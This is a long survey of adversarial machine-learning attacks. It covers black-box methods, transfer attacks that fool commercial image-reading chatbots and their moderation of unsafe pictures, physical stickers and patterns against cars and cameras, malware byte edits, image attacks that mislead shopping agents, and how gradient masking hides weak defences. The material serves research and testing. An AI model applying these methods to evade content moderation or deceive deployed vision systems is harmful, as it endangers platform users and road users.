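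On this view, a robust network gives up some of the capacity that packing provides, and methods for making networks easier to interpret should also make them more robust. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links superposition to adversarial vulnerability. But Gorton and Lewis say that nobody can yet change the amount of superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness, so they can't tell how much of the vulnerability it causes. Even some of their toy networks with equal packing differed in robustness. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which first proposed the link, left open how far it applied in practice, because other theories explain adversarial examples without it. Goodfellow and colleagues' results give another reason for caution, since a classifier with no hidden neurons, and so nowhere to pack features,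 mislabelled 99.9% of their altered digits.

These explanations are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. An attacker could exploit a classifier that was trained on too few pictures, has a nearly linear response, and uses predictive features that overlap inside the network. The relabelling experiment is the strongest evidence, because it rules out the possibility that all perturbations are accidents of one model. None of the explanations is certain enough for a defender to rely on the remedy it suggests without attacking the finished model as a test.

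### Perturbations that affect people

People may also use these features to some extent. In one case, a computed alteration made a photograph of a dog look like a cat to people as well as to classifiers. A 2019 study reported that people shown adversarial images can guess how machines will label them. But they could do this without being misled, since someone can see that a picture shows a dog and still notice what might suggest a cat.

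If people also see a cat in the altered picture, the classifier may not have made a mistake. This becomes a practical problem when large perturbations are allowed. Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST network with perturbations of up to 4.5 in the ℓ2 norm and noted that some of the resulting digits could confuse a person. A tester using perturbations that large could mix the altered pictures with others that carry random noise of the same size, then ask people what each picture shows without telling them which kind it is. If people misread the altered pictures more often than the noisy ones, the perturbation is affecting them too, and the pictures they misread should not count against the model.

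## Crafting misleading inputs without access to the model

Projected gradient descent and Carlini and Wagner's attack both follow the gradient of the loss, which an online service doesn't reveal. An attacker who sees only the model's answers can instead compute the gradient on a surrogate, a model the attacker controls and uses as a stand-in for the target. The attacker can also estimate which way to change the input from the target's confidence scores or, if the service returns only a label, from the points where the label changes.

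### Transfer from a surrogate

Szegedy and colleagues noticed in 2013 that pictures altered to fool one network often fooled another with a different design or different training data. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) used this to design an attack in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. The attacker, who sees only the target's labels, sends the target a small set of inputs and trains a surrogate on the labels that come back. The attacker then uses the surrogate's gradients to find the changes to these inputs that would affect its answers most, makes those changes, has the target label the new inputs, and continues training on the larger set. After a few rounds, the attacker runs an ordinary white-box attack on the surrogate and sends the resulting adversarial examples to the target. Papernot and colleagues used 6,400 queries to build a surrogate for a commercial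 service's classifier of handwritten digits, and the classifier mislabelled 84% of their adversarial examples.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that many perturbations change predictive features that people overlook. If they are right, this helps explain transfer, because two models trained on similar pictures would learn many of the same features. But a perturbation can also exploit quirks found only in the surrogate, and the longer an attack optimises against that model, the more of them it can exploit.

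An ensemble of surrogates reduces this overfitting. Suppose one change lowers the score for "stop" by 2 on one surrogate and does nothing to two others, while a second change lowers it by 1 on all three. An attack on the first surrogate alone would choose the first change, but an attack on the average score would choose the second, which lowers the average by 1 instead of 0.67 and is more likely to work on a fourth model. The surrogates should also differ from one another. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combined an encoder trained to match pictures with captions, one trained on pictures alone, and one from a model that answers questions about pictures. Its targeted attack succeeded on four commercial models 63% of the time on average, against 48% for the best earlier method tested.

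Varying the view of the image has a similar effect. At each step, the attacker randomly crops, resizes or tilts the image before computing the gradient, so the perturbation has to work on many versions of it and can't depend on the exact position of each pixel. Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, crafted images on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and tested them on ConViT, which has a different architecture. Without varied views, 13.7% of the attacks succeeded. Random changes of perspective, as if the camera had moved, raised this to 49.3%. Free-form warping, which stretches the image like rubber, allows more kinds of distortion but reached only 23.0%, so more variety is not always better. Liang and colleagues suspect that warping disturbs the gradient's direction, whereas a change of perspective keeps straight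 lines straight.

A transfer attack that uses a downloaded surrogate needs no queries to the target until the attacker submits the finished input. This suits a tester whose threat model allows very few queries, or whose target returns only free text. A failed transfer is weak evidence of robustness, since a better surrogate might have succeeded.

### Estimating a direction from scores

A service that returns precise confidence scores lets the attacker measure slopes directly. The attacker queries it twice, once with one colour value raised slightly and once with that value lowered by the same amount. If the loss is 0.172 with the value raised by 0.01 and 0.168 with it lowered by 0.01, the slope is (0.172 − 0.168) / 0.02 = 0.2. A 32 by 32 colour picture has 3,072 values, so a single gradient takes 6,144 queries, and twenty steps of projected gradient descent would take 122,880. A single gradient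 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes 301,056 queries.

ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), a 2017 attack, measures slopes in this way but doesn't measure the whole gradient before adjusting the input. It repeatedly picks a few values at random, measures their slopes and adjusts those values. Attackers can also search over a coarse pattern and enlarge it. An 8 by 8 colour pattern has only 192 values, so measuring its full gradient takes 384 queries, but the pattern can't include fine detail.

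Another way to use fewer queries is to change all the values at once. The attacker queries the model with a faint pattern of random noise added to the picture, then with the same pattern subtracted from it. The difference in loss gives the slope along that pattern, and the attacker should move somewhat in whichever direction raises the loss. Averaging many patterns, each weighted by its slope, gives an estimate of the gradient. The best-known attack of this kind is NES, named after natural evolution strategies.

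With 50 patterns, estimating the gradient for a 32 by 32 picture takes 100 queries instead of 6,144. The estimate is rough, and a small step along it typically raises the loss only about 13% as fast as an equal step along the true gradient. But the attacker can take 61 such steps with the queries needed for one exact gradient, making a new estimate after each step. If the slopes stayed constant, the 61 steps together would raise the loss nearly eight times as much as a single step of the same size along the true gradient. The estimated steps also move the picture in directions that don't raise the loss, so they use more of the perturbation budget than exact steps would for the same gain.

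In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used NES to attack Inception v3, whose input pictures have 268,203 values. The attack could change each value by at most ε = 0.05, or nearly 13 colour steps. It produced a chosen wrong label 99.2% of the time, with a median of 11,550 queries, about 2% of the number needed for one exact gradient.

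Random search attacks don't use gradients. Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues introduced in 2020, starts by adding vertical stripes at the maximum allowed change, ε. It then repeatedly picks a random square region, shifts each colour in it up or down to that limit, and keeps the change only if the loss rises. The squares get smaller as the attack proceeds. On Inception v3 with ε = 0.05, it caused an error in 99.7% of pictures within 10,000 queries, with a mean of 197 queries and a median of 24. A limit of 1,000 queries per attacker may therefore not stop someone who will accept any error. These counts aren't directly comparable with the NES figure, which is for causing a chosen error, a harder task.

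### Using labels alone

When a service returns only a label, most small changes to an input leave the output the same. The label is informative only near the decision boundary, the surface in the space of possible inputs where the label changes. To find this boundary, the attacker takes the original picture and one that the model already mislabels, and blends them in equal parts. If the model mislabels the blend, the boundary lies between the blend and the original; otherwise, it lies between the blend and the mislabelled picture. The attacker then repeats the process on that interval, halving it with each query. If the two starting pictures are 16 apart in the ℓ2 norm, ten queries locate the boundary to within 16/1,024, or about 0.016.

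The blend still looks wrong to a person, so the attacker has to move along the boundary towards a point closer to the original. Boundary Attack, published by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge in 2018, does this by trial and error. It takes a random step sideways, then a small step towards the original, and keeps the new picture only if the label is still wrong. HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2020), estimates which way to go:

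1. Find a point on the boundary by bisection.
2. Add many small random patterns to that point and record which of them give the wrong label.
3. Average the patterns, counting those that give the wrong label as positive and the others as negative. The average points roughly at right angles to the boundary, into the region of wrong labels.
4. Step in that direction, then return to the boundary by bisection along the line to the original.
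5. Repeat until the distance is within the budget or the queries run out.

At the boundary, a label gives only a little less information than a score. For a 32 by 32 picture and a nearly flat boundary, 100 such labels give a direction about as accurate as the 100-query estimate from scores. Label-only attacks need more queries mostly because they start with a picture far from the original and have to find the boundary again after every move. On large photographs, Boundary Attack used about 1.2 million queries per picture. A label-only version of NES, which approximates a score by counting how often the label stays the same under random noise, needed a median of 2.7 million queries to produce a chosen error, with a 90% success rate. HopSkipJump needs far fewer queries than Boundary Attack to reach the same distance from the original.

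These attacks gradually shrink a large perturbation, so their result depends on when they stop. A tester who stops after 1,000 queries and finds a distance of 12 steps, against a budget of 8, has shown only that the attack needs more than 1,000 queries to get within the budget. A plot of distance against queries shows more than a single success rate, including what an attacker with a different query limit could achieve.

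For the traffic-sign classifier in the earlier table, which returns all its scores, a black-box tester would start with Square Attack because it needs few queries, and then use NES to produce the chosen error. If the service returned only "stop" or "speed limit", the tester would use HopSkipJump. Transfer is worth trying in both cases, and a transferred picture can be the starting point for either kind of query attack. The query counts also apply only if the service keeps answering, and thousands of nearly identical pictures from one account might attract attention.

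### Tests on commercial models that read images

Chatbots that accept pictures usually reply in free text, so an attacker gets neither class scores nor a fixed label. Most recent attacks on them rely on transfer, often with versions of CLIP as the surrogates. CLIP is a public model with one encoder for pictures and one for captions. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers, and training brings the lists for a picture and its caption close together. An attacker picks a source picture and an unrelated target picture, then alters the source until the surrogates encode it much like the target. If the chatbot's own encoder has learned similar features, the chatbot will describe the target's content when shown the altered picture.

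*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops O-Attack from this method. O-Attack compares several late layers of three CLIP encoders and randomly switches off parts of them, whereas earlier attacks mostly compared the encoders' final outputs. It also penalises perturbations that work much better on some surrogates or views than on others. The test used 1,000 source photographs, 1,000 targets and a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the 8/255 in the earlier examples. The commercial model described both the altered picture and the target, and an AI judge rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 counted as a success.

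By that measure, O-Attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten models, ranging from 62.3% on MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% on Grok. The best rival averaged 65.5%, and M-Attack, an earlier method with the same surrogates, averaged 36.2%. Nie and colleagues call all ten models "frontier", but the identifiers they list include light versions, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the average doesn't describe the companies' strongest systems.

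On six of the ten models, O-Attack's success rate averaged 81.4% at 16/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. Using three random views per step instead of ten reduced the 81.4% to 71.7%, but cut the time per picture on one graphics card from about 245 seconds to 86. With only one or two surrogates, the average was between 60% and 75%.

Nie and colleagues also ran two tests that depend less on how similar two descriptions are. In one, six commercial models answered questions about pictures, and their accuracy fell from 60.7% on the originals to 16.1% on the altered versions. In the other, two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, checked pictures for violence, sexual content or other prohibited material. O-Attack cut the share of unsafe pictures detected from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. The second test is the stronger evidence of practical harm,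 since a person who uploads a picture to a moderated site can adjust every pixel. Both companies have since released newer models, and Nie and colleagues warn against applying one version's results to another.

### How the test of success changes the result

Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used the same types of surrogate, the same budget and 1,000 pairs of pictures for an attack called FRA-Attack. It concentrates on differences between neighbouring parts of the target picture, which the global encoding tends to average out. It also smooths the gradient, on the theory that its finest detail is mostly peculiar to the surrogate. Like Nie and colleagues, they count a success when the judge's score exceeds 0.5, but they also give results at three other thresholds:

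| Share of FRA-Attack attempts scoring above | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.3% | 46.9% | 33.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.1% | 72.9% | 57.3% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.9% | 67.4% | 45.5% | 5.2% |

All the figures in a row come from the same altered pictures and the same replies. Depending on the score that counts as success, a report could truthfully give the attack's success rate on GPT-5.4 as three in four or one in 26. The range is this wide because the judge is instructed to give 0.3 to 0.5 to descriptions that share a general theme, 0.5 to 0.7 to those with the same subject but missing details or a different perspective, and 1.0 only to those nearly identical in meaning.

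Many successes at 0.5 are partial. In one of Nie and colleagues' examples, the source image showed a motorboat and the target showed a field of sheep. Several models described sheep looking out of a truck or trailer, and one called the picture a surreal edited image. These descriptions could be enough for an attacker who wants to hide the boat, but not for one who needs the model to report a particular scene.

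A threshold of 0.9 may be too strict, because two descriptions of the unaltered target by the same model might not score that high against each other. A tester can check this by having the model describe the target twice and scoring one description against the other. The tester can also score the description of the unaltered source against the target, which shows how often the judge finds a match without any attack. Yuan and colleagues' results for Gemma 3 27B, an open model, suggest that this second check matters. Four old attacks that almost never worked on the other models scored above 0.3 on Gemma in 54% to 68% of cases, which makes FRA-Attack's 77.3% on the same model much less impressive.

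Counting keywords relies less on a judge's sense of similarity, but the result still depends on how strict the criterion is. Yuan and colleagues extracted up to three nouns from each target's description. At least one of these nouns appeared in 73% of GPT-5.4's replies to FRA-Attack's pictures, and all of them appeared in 20%.

An attack's success rate can depend even more on whether any error counts or only the one the attacker chose. Li and colleagues reported that their attack made Claude 3.5 describe the target picture in 8.2% of cases, but made its description stop matching the source picture in 66.7%. For GPT-5, the figures were 88.0% and 99.2%. Part of the 66.7% may be ordinary variation between descriptions. A much weaker attack, which made Claude 3.5 describe the target in only 0.1% of cases, still made its description stop matching the source in 36.1%.

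*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) uses an even more lenient threshold, counting any score of at least 0.3 as a success. Its attack, VISTA, finds the regions of the source picture that most affect a model's description by covering parts of the picture and querying the model. It then concentrates the perturbation in those regions, using surrogate models to compute the gradients. One version queries the target itself 121 times per picture, once about the whole picture and three times about each of 40 partly covered copies. It succeeded on GPT-5 in 97% of cases at a threshold of 0.3, but in 69% at 0.5, 45% at 0.7 and 28% at 0.8. Another version, which queried an open model instead and sent the target no queries while building the attack, reached 93% at 0.3.

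Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy have some support for their threshold. Three people who did not know the judge's decisions examined 300 replies to pictures from the second version. By majority vote, they judged that 77.7% matched the target, close to the judge's 79.3%. People therefore seem to accept a fairly loose match. The high scores on Gemma are a reason to repeat this check for each model.

Using the same threshold does not guarantee that results from different papers are comparable. For M-Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Nie and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues found similar success rates at 0.5, 42.8% and 42.1% respectively. At 0.3, however, Yuan and colleagues found 77.0%, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found 9.0%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested 100 pairs, and their 95% confidence interval runs from 4.8% to 16.2%, so chance can't explain the gap. The most likely cause is a difference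 in how the two teams ran M-Attack. VISTA's largest reported gain is also on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where it reached 70% compared with M-Attack's 9%, and that gain would disappear if the 77% figure is right.

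## Attacks on cameras, vehicles and other deployed systems

An attacker who uploads a picture to a chatbot chooses every pixel value, but one who wants to fool a car or a security camera has to print the perturbation or paint it on an object, and the camera then photographs the result. If two neighbouring printed pixels carry changes of +8 and −8, and the camera's pixel grid is offset from the printed one by half a pixel, a sensor pixel collects half of each change and they cancel. Printers also get colours slightly wrong, and a passing cloud can change every value by more than the whole perturbation budget.

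In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial examples, photographed them with a phone from almost straight ahead, and found that some still fooled a classifier. Other groups found that small changes in angle or lighting often undid the effect. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues responded by accounting for those changes when generating their examples.

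### Optimising over many views

Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for an altered picture x′ that minimises an average:

E over τ ∼ T of [ L(τ(x′), t) + λ · d(τ(x′), τ(x)) ]

Each τ is a transformation the picture might undergo before the model receives it, such as a 20° rotation in dim light. T is the range of these transformations, with a probability for each, and E is the expected value, or average, over T. L is the loss for the wrong label t that the attacker wants. d measures how different the altered and original pictures look after the same transformation, using a colour scale on which distances roughly match perceived differences, and λ sets the weight given to d.

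As with an ensemble of surrogates, averaging steers the attack towards a perturbation that works fairly well in every view, rather than one that works perfectly from the front and fails from the side. The attacker can't compute the average over every possible view, so they draw a random sample at each step, compute the gradient through each transformation, and move along the mean gradient. For a solid object, x is the coloured texture on its surface and τ is a computer rendering of the object in some pose. Each pixel in a simple rendering is a weighted sum of texture colours plus a constant, which makes it easy to pass the gradient back to the texture. Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 views, at least 8 of them new at each step, and also simulated camera noise and errors in the printer's colours.

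Athalye and colleagues tested the method on Inception v3 with white-box access and randomly chosen wrong labels. For 1,000 flat pictures, the classifier gave the chosen label in 96.4% of simulated views on average. For 200 simulated textures on ten kinds of object, the figure was 83.4%. They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and photographed each 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and gave it another wrong label in 16. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 and gave it another wrong label in 31. Covering more kinds of view generally requires a larger perturbation. By their measure, the average change for solid objects was about a hundred times as large as for flat pictures.

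### Glasses, stickers and patches

An attacker who doesn't need the change to be faint can put a conspicuous pattern in a small area. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues printed patterned spectacle frames to fool face-recognition networks. They optimised the pattern over several photographs of the wearer, avoiding colours the printer could not reproduce and favouring smooth patches of colour, which cameras capture more reliably than isolated pixels. In indoor tests, a network identified one male researcher as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of images. Two other attempts to impersonate a chosen person worked only about 16% of the time.

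Eykholt and colleagues used an algorithm called RP2 (robust physical perturbations) to design black and white stickers, which they put on a real stop sign. A classifier trained on American road signs gave the sign the wrong label they had chosen in all the stationary photographs and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. Samuels (2017) pointed out in a news report that anyone with a colour printer could in theory make such images. In 2017, Brown and colleagues printed a patch computed over many scenes, positions and sizes, so the attacker need not know what else will be in view. A classifier gave the label "toaster" when the patch was placed beside a banana.

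The stop-sign classifier in this experiment had an easier task than a car's software because it received pictures already cropped to the sign. A car needs a detector, which searches the whole scene for signs and labels each one it finds. Researchers later tried to make detectors miss a real sign or report one that wasn't there.

### Tests on cars on the market

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three hiding attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024, from leading brands in the United States. They had no access to the cars' software, so they computed the stickers on two public detectors and relied on them transferring to the cars. They drove each car towards the sign at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park, in sunshine, and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver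 needed it. They tested 30 combinations, using the stop and speed-limit signs that each car supported, and ran each three times.

Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, whereas the original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%. Both hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs. One used RP2, which had the lowest reported transfer rate, 18.9%. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, had fooled an unidentified commercial car in its original paper but failed in every run here. An attack's performance on research models was therefore a poor guide to whether it would work on a given car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports tests that consistently fooled one commercial car in ordinary driving. That result is compatible with the low success rate here, because it shows that a particular system can be vulnerable but not how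 many others are.

The two sets of rates also measure different things. Earlier papers mostly counted the video frames, or the ranges of distance, in which the detector missed the sign. Wang and colleagues found that such counts can be very misleading for a car that keeps detected signs in memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute, and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds and cleared it only on passing its position, a behaviour Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation.

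If a car needs to detect a sign only once, an attack that hides the sign has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack independently succeeds at each with probability 0.9, it hides the sign for the whole approach 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. A fake sign needs just one false detection, so under the same assumptions an attack that works 10% of the time at each moment succeeds in 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% of approaches. When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier hiding attacks by whether the sign stayed hidden for the whole approach, some with reported success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

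However, memorisation can't fully explain why the attacks failed on the road. The one car without it resisted all six combinations tried, and the car that was fooled twice had it. Differences between the public detectors and the cars' own models probably also contributed, but the cars' software is secret, so nobody outside the companies can check. The tests also covered only slow driving in good light. At 5 mph a camera captures many more images of a sign than at 40 mph, which makes the sign harder to hide.

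### Stripes and stereo cameras

Some vehicles and robots judge distance with two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two pictures, and a distant one in almost the same position. The difference in position, measured in pixels, is called the disparity:

distance = focal length × spacing between the cameras / disparity

Stereo depth software matches each point in the left camera's picture with the same point in the right camera's, and calculates distance from the shift between them, called the disparity. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) used cameras 0.3 metres apart on a test vehicle to match common driving systems. With that spacing and an assumed focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object with a disparity of 30 pixels is 1,000 × 0.3 / 30 = 10 metres away. If the object carries identical stripes that repeat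 every 10 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour. The measured disparity then becomes 40 or 20 pixels, and the object appears to be 7.5 or 15 metres away.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) describes work by Sara Rampazzi's group and two Japanese universities for the ACM CCS security conference that November. The researchers found that such patterns can mislead several sensors, conventional matching algorithms and AI models. In a driving scenario, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of the vehicle behind judged part of it to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The group tested this in simulation and with a real vehicle and sensors at a controlled site. The announcement shows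 that the effect can occur on real equipment, but it gives no success rates, so how reliably it occurs is unclear. Rampazzi stresses that no attacker is necessary, since an ordinary fence can have the same regular pattern.

Other attacks had already deceived commercial stereo cameras. *DoubleStar* created false obstacles by shining two light sources at the ZED and Intel RealSense cameras. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that repeating an optimised texture worked in digital tests but performed poorly when printed. Leaving regular gaps between the repeats to form a striped patch made it much more effective, and the printed version also fooled a RealSense camera. These tests show that the cameras can misread depth, but a car that also uses radar or lidar might not act on the error.

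### Files and network traffic that must still work

Unlike a picture, which is valid with any colour values from 0 to 255, a program can stop running if one byte is changed. A malware author must therefore alter only bytes that the computer ignores, such as padding, or replace instructions with others that do the same thing. A small step along the gradient is also meaningless, because byte values have no useful order and changing a byte from 65 to 66 may produce an entirely different instruction.

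*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a two-stage attack on a model in Gmail that identifies a file's type and sends it to a suitable malware scanner. The attack first uses the gradient to list promising byte positions and replacement values, then tries several of these changes on the model and keeps the best. Changing 13 bytes fooled the model in 90% of cases, so malware could go to the wrong scanner. Google has since deployed a defence, and changing 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time against it. The paper also considers an attacker who picks the candidate changes at random instead of using the gradient.

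Some features of network traffic depend on others, so an attacker can't change each one freely. An intrusion detector might record that a connection sent 10 packets and 5,000 bytes in total, an average of 500 bytes per packet. An attack that changes only the average, to 450, produces a record that no real connection could have. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites these dependencies as one reason to doubt that gradient attacks on such detectors are practical. Real intruders also can't see the detector's gradients, and the detector isn't designed to answer outsiders' queries.

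### Shopping agents

A merchant on a shopping site fully controls a product's picture, which is almost the access that the digital attacks assume. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) studied how such a merchant might mislead an agent, a program that uses a language model to operate apps for someone. The researchers showed agents screenshots with an expensive item and a cheap one and told them to buy the cheapest. Their attack, PriceBlind, altered the expensive item's picture by at most 8/255. It raised the probability that surrogate models would click on that item and moved the picture's encoding towards those of 500 cheap products.

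| Change to the screenshot | Mobile-Agent-v2 chose the expensive item |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Random noise, 8/255 | 7% |
| A visible "Best Deal" label | 32% |
| A pop-up | 45% |
| PriceBlind, with white-box access | 82% |

Without access to the target model, PriceBlind succeeded 41% of the time on GPT-4o, 39% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 35% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which newer models have replaced. Pop-ups reached about half those rates without optimisation. Qian and Kang acknowledge that the attacker must know where the product will appear on the screen, which a merchant normally doesn't. The commercial models also made only a single choice from a screenshot and didn't carry out a whole purchase. A procedure that checked the choice before acting, combined with more robust image encoders, cut the success rate to below 10% but reduced ordinary accuracy somewhat.

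### What real attackers do

Few documented incidents, if any, involve a criminal who computed a perturbation to fool a deployed model. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no such cases. They also obtained data from a security company's detector of phishing pages, which imitate a trusted site to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages, most of them unlike anything in its training data. In a smaller set that the researchers examined closely, attackers had used decades-old tricks, including the cropping and blurring mentioned earlier.

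This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses better ones. The company's sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, and a well-optimised page might have been misclassified with high confidence and so left out. Victims may also never learn why a model failed, so an incident database may not record the cause. When Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients, they answer "We cannot prove it (yet)". In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cited their finding that there was no concrete evidence of intruders using gradients.

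The closest recent cases are public demonstrations of patterns meant to confuse surveillance systems. *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (Tsui, 2026) describes the security researcher Bill Swearingen's patterns for clothing and car wraps, which can hinder some surveillance algorithms. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports an attempt to confuse the roadside cameras of Flock, a company that supplies many American police forces. Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* (2025) reports that a driver in Florida could go to jail for using a sticker with this kind of pattern on a number plate.

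The effort these attacks take probably explains much of why they are more common in research than in crime. *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, compares them to breaking a cipher, which is usually harder than breaking into the computer that runs it. Someone who wants to steal a model or its training data may find it easier to break into an unpatched server than to send the model thousands of careful queries. The model is also often only one part of the system. Facebook's spam filter has several layers, the first of which aim to stop large-scale attacks, and a spammer has to get past all of them without immediate feedback.

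Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort in queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing pages. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences and found that only three gave any cost in dollars, and none of those three counted people's work.

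## Checking whether a defence works

When an attack finds no adversarial example within the budget, either none exists or the search failed. Researchers have often mistaken a failed search for a robust model. The usual cause is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

### How gradients become useless

Suppose a defender rounds each colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before an image reaches the classifier, hoping to erase small perturbations. Every value from 120 to 135, for example, becomes 128. The rounding also disables projected gradient descent. Raising a value from 130 to 131 leaves the classifier's input at 128, so the loss doesn't change and the slope is zero. The attack therefore doesn't change the image after its random start, and the defender measures a robust accuracy close to the clean accuracy.

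The adversarial examples still exist. Raising the value from 130 to 136 moves it into the next band, which turns a change of 6 into a change of 16. An attacker with a budget of 8 only needs to know which way to push a value, and can always move it into at least one neighbouring band, because the 17 values within reach don't all fit into a band of 16.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) find the direction with a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the picture through the real defence, including the rounding, and computes the classifier's slopes at the rounded picture. To carry those slopes back to the original pixels, the attacker treats rounding as if it left its input unchanged, which gives it a slope of 1. If the classifier's slope at 128 is positive, the attacker raises the original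 value from 130 to 132, 134 and then 136. The first two moves leave the classifier's input at 128, and the third changes it to 144.

If a step in the defence alters the picture more than rounding does, the attacker replaces it with a smooth function that roughly imitates it. The attacker should use the replacement only in the backward calculation. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both directions, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another. Because the slopes are approximate, the attack often needs more iterations.

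Randomness also masks gradients, since a gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. Attackers deal with this by using expectation over transformation, the averaging method that produced the 3D-printed turtle. Defences that run a network in a loop can make gradients vanish or explode. In that case, the attacker rewrites the input in terms of other variables so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking even in models whose every component is differentiable.

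### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspect the attack rather than credit the defence:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. Many small steps should do at least as well as one large step, so the iterative attack has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
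- An unlimited budget leaves some accuracy, although the attacker could replace the whole picture.
- A much larger budget hardly raises the success rate.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 or more tries, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of models for reading ballots, gives an example of the third sign. One network kept 16% accuracy under an iterative attack with a budget of 255/255, which is enough to turn a black pixel white, so the network's robust accuracy at smaller budgets was also suspect.

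These signs can't rule out masking. Athalye and colleagues warn that they may not cover every case, and a defence can pass several of these checks yet still measure as robust mostly because the attack used to test it was weak.

### The record of broken defences

Defensive distillation seemed to stop 99.5% of attempts until Carlini and Wagner's attacks defeated it completely. It had a numerical flaw. During training, distillation divides the logits by a constant, say 100, before applying softmax, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times as large. In use, the network skips the division, so the stop sign's logits of 4, 2 and 1 become 400, 200 and 100. The score for "speed limit" is then about e⁻²⁰⁰, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. This makes the score for "stop" exactly 1, and the loss and its slopes are all 0. The gap between the logits still has a slope, and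 Carlini and Wagner's attack followed that slope.

Other defenders tried to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten such methods from seven papers. Many missed adversarial examples even when the attacker didn't know which defence was in place. All ten failed when the attacker chose a loss function suited to the detector.

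Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. Under the new attacks, four of these fell to 0% accuracy, and the other three fell to 5%, 9% and 55%. Each attack stayed within the budget set in the defence's own paper. The remaining two defences were forms of adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples generated against it. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255.

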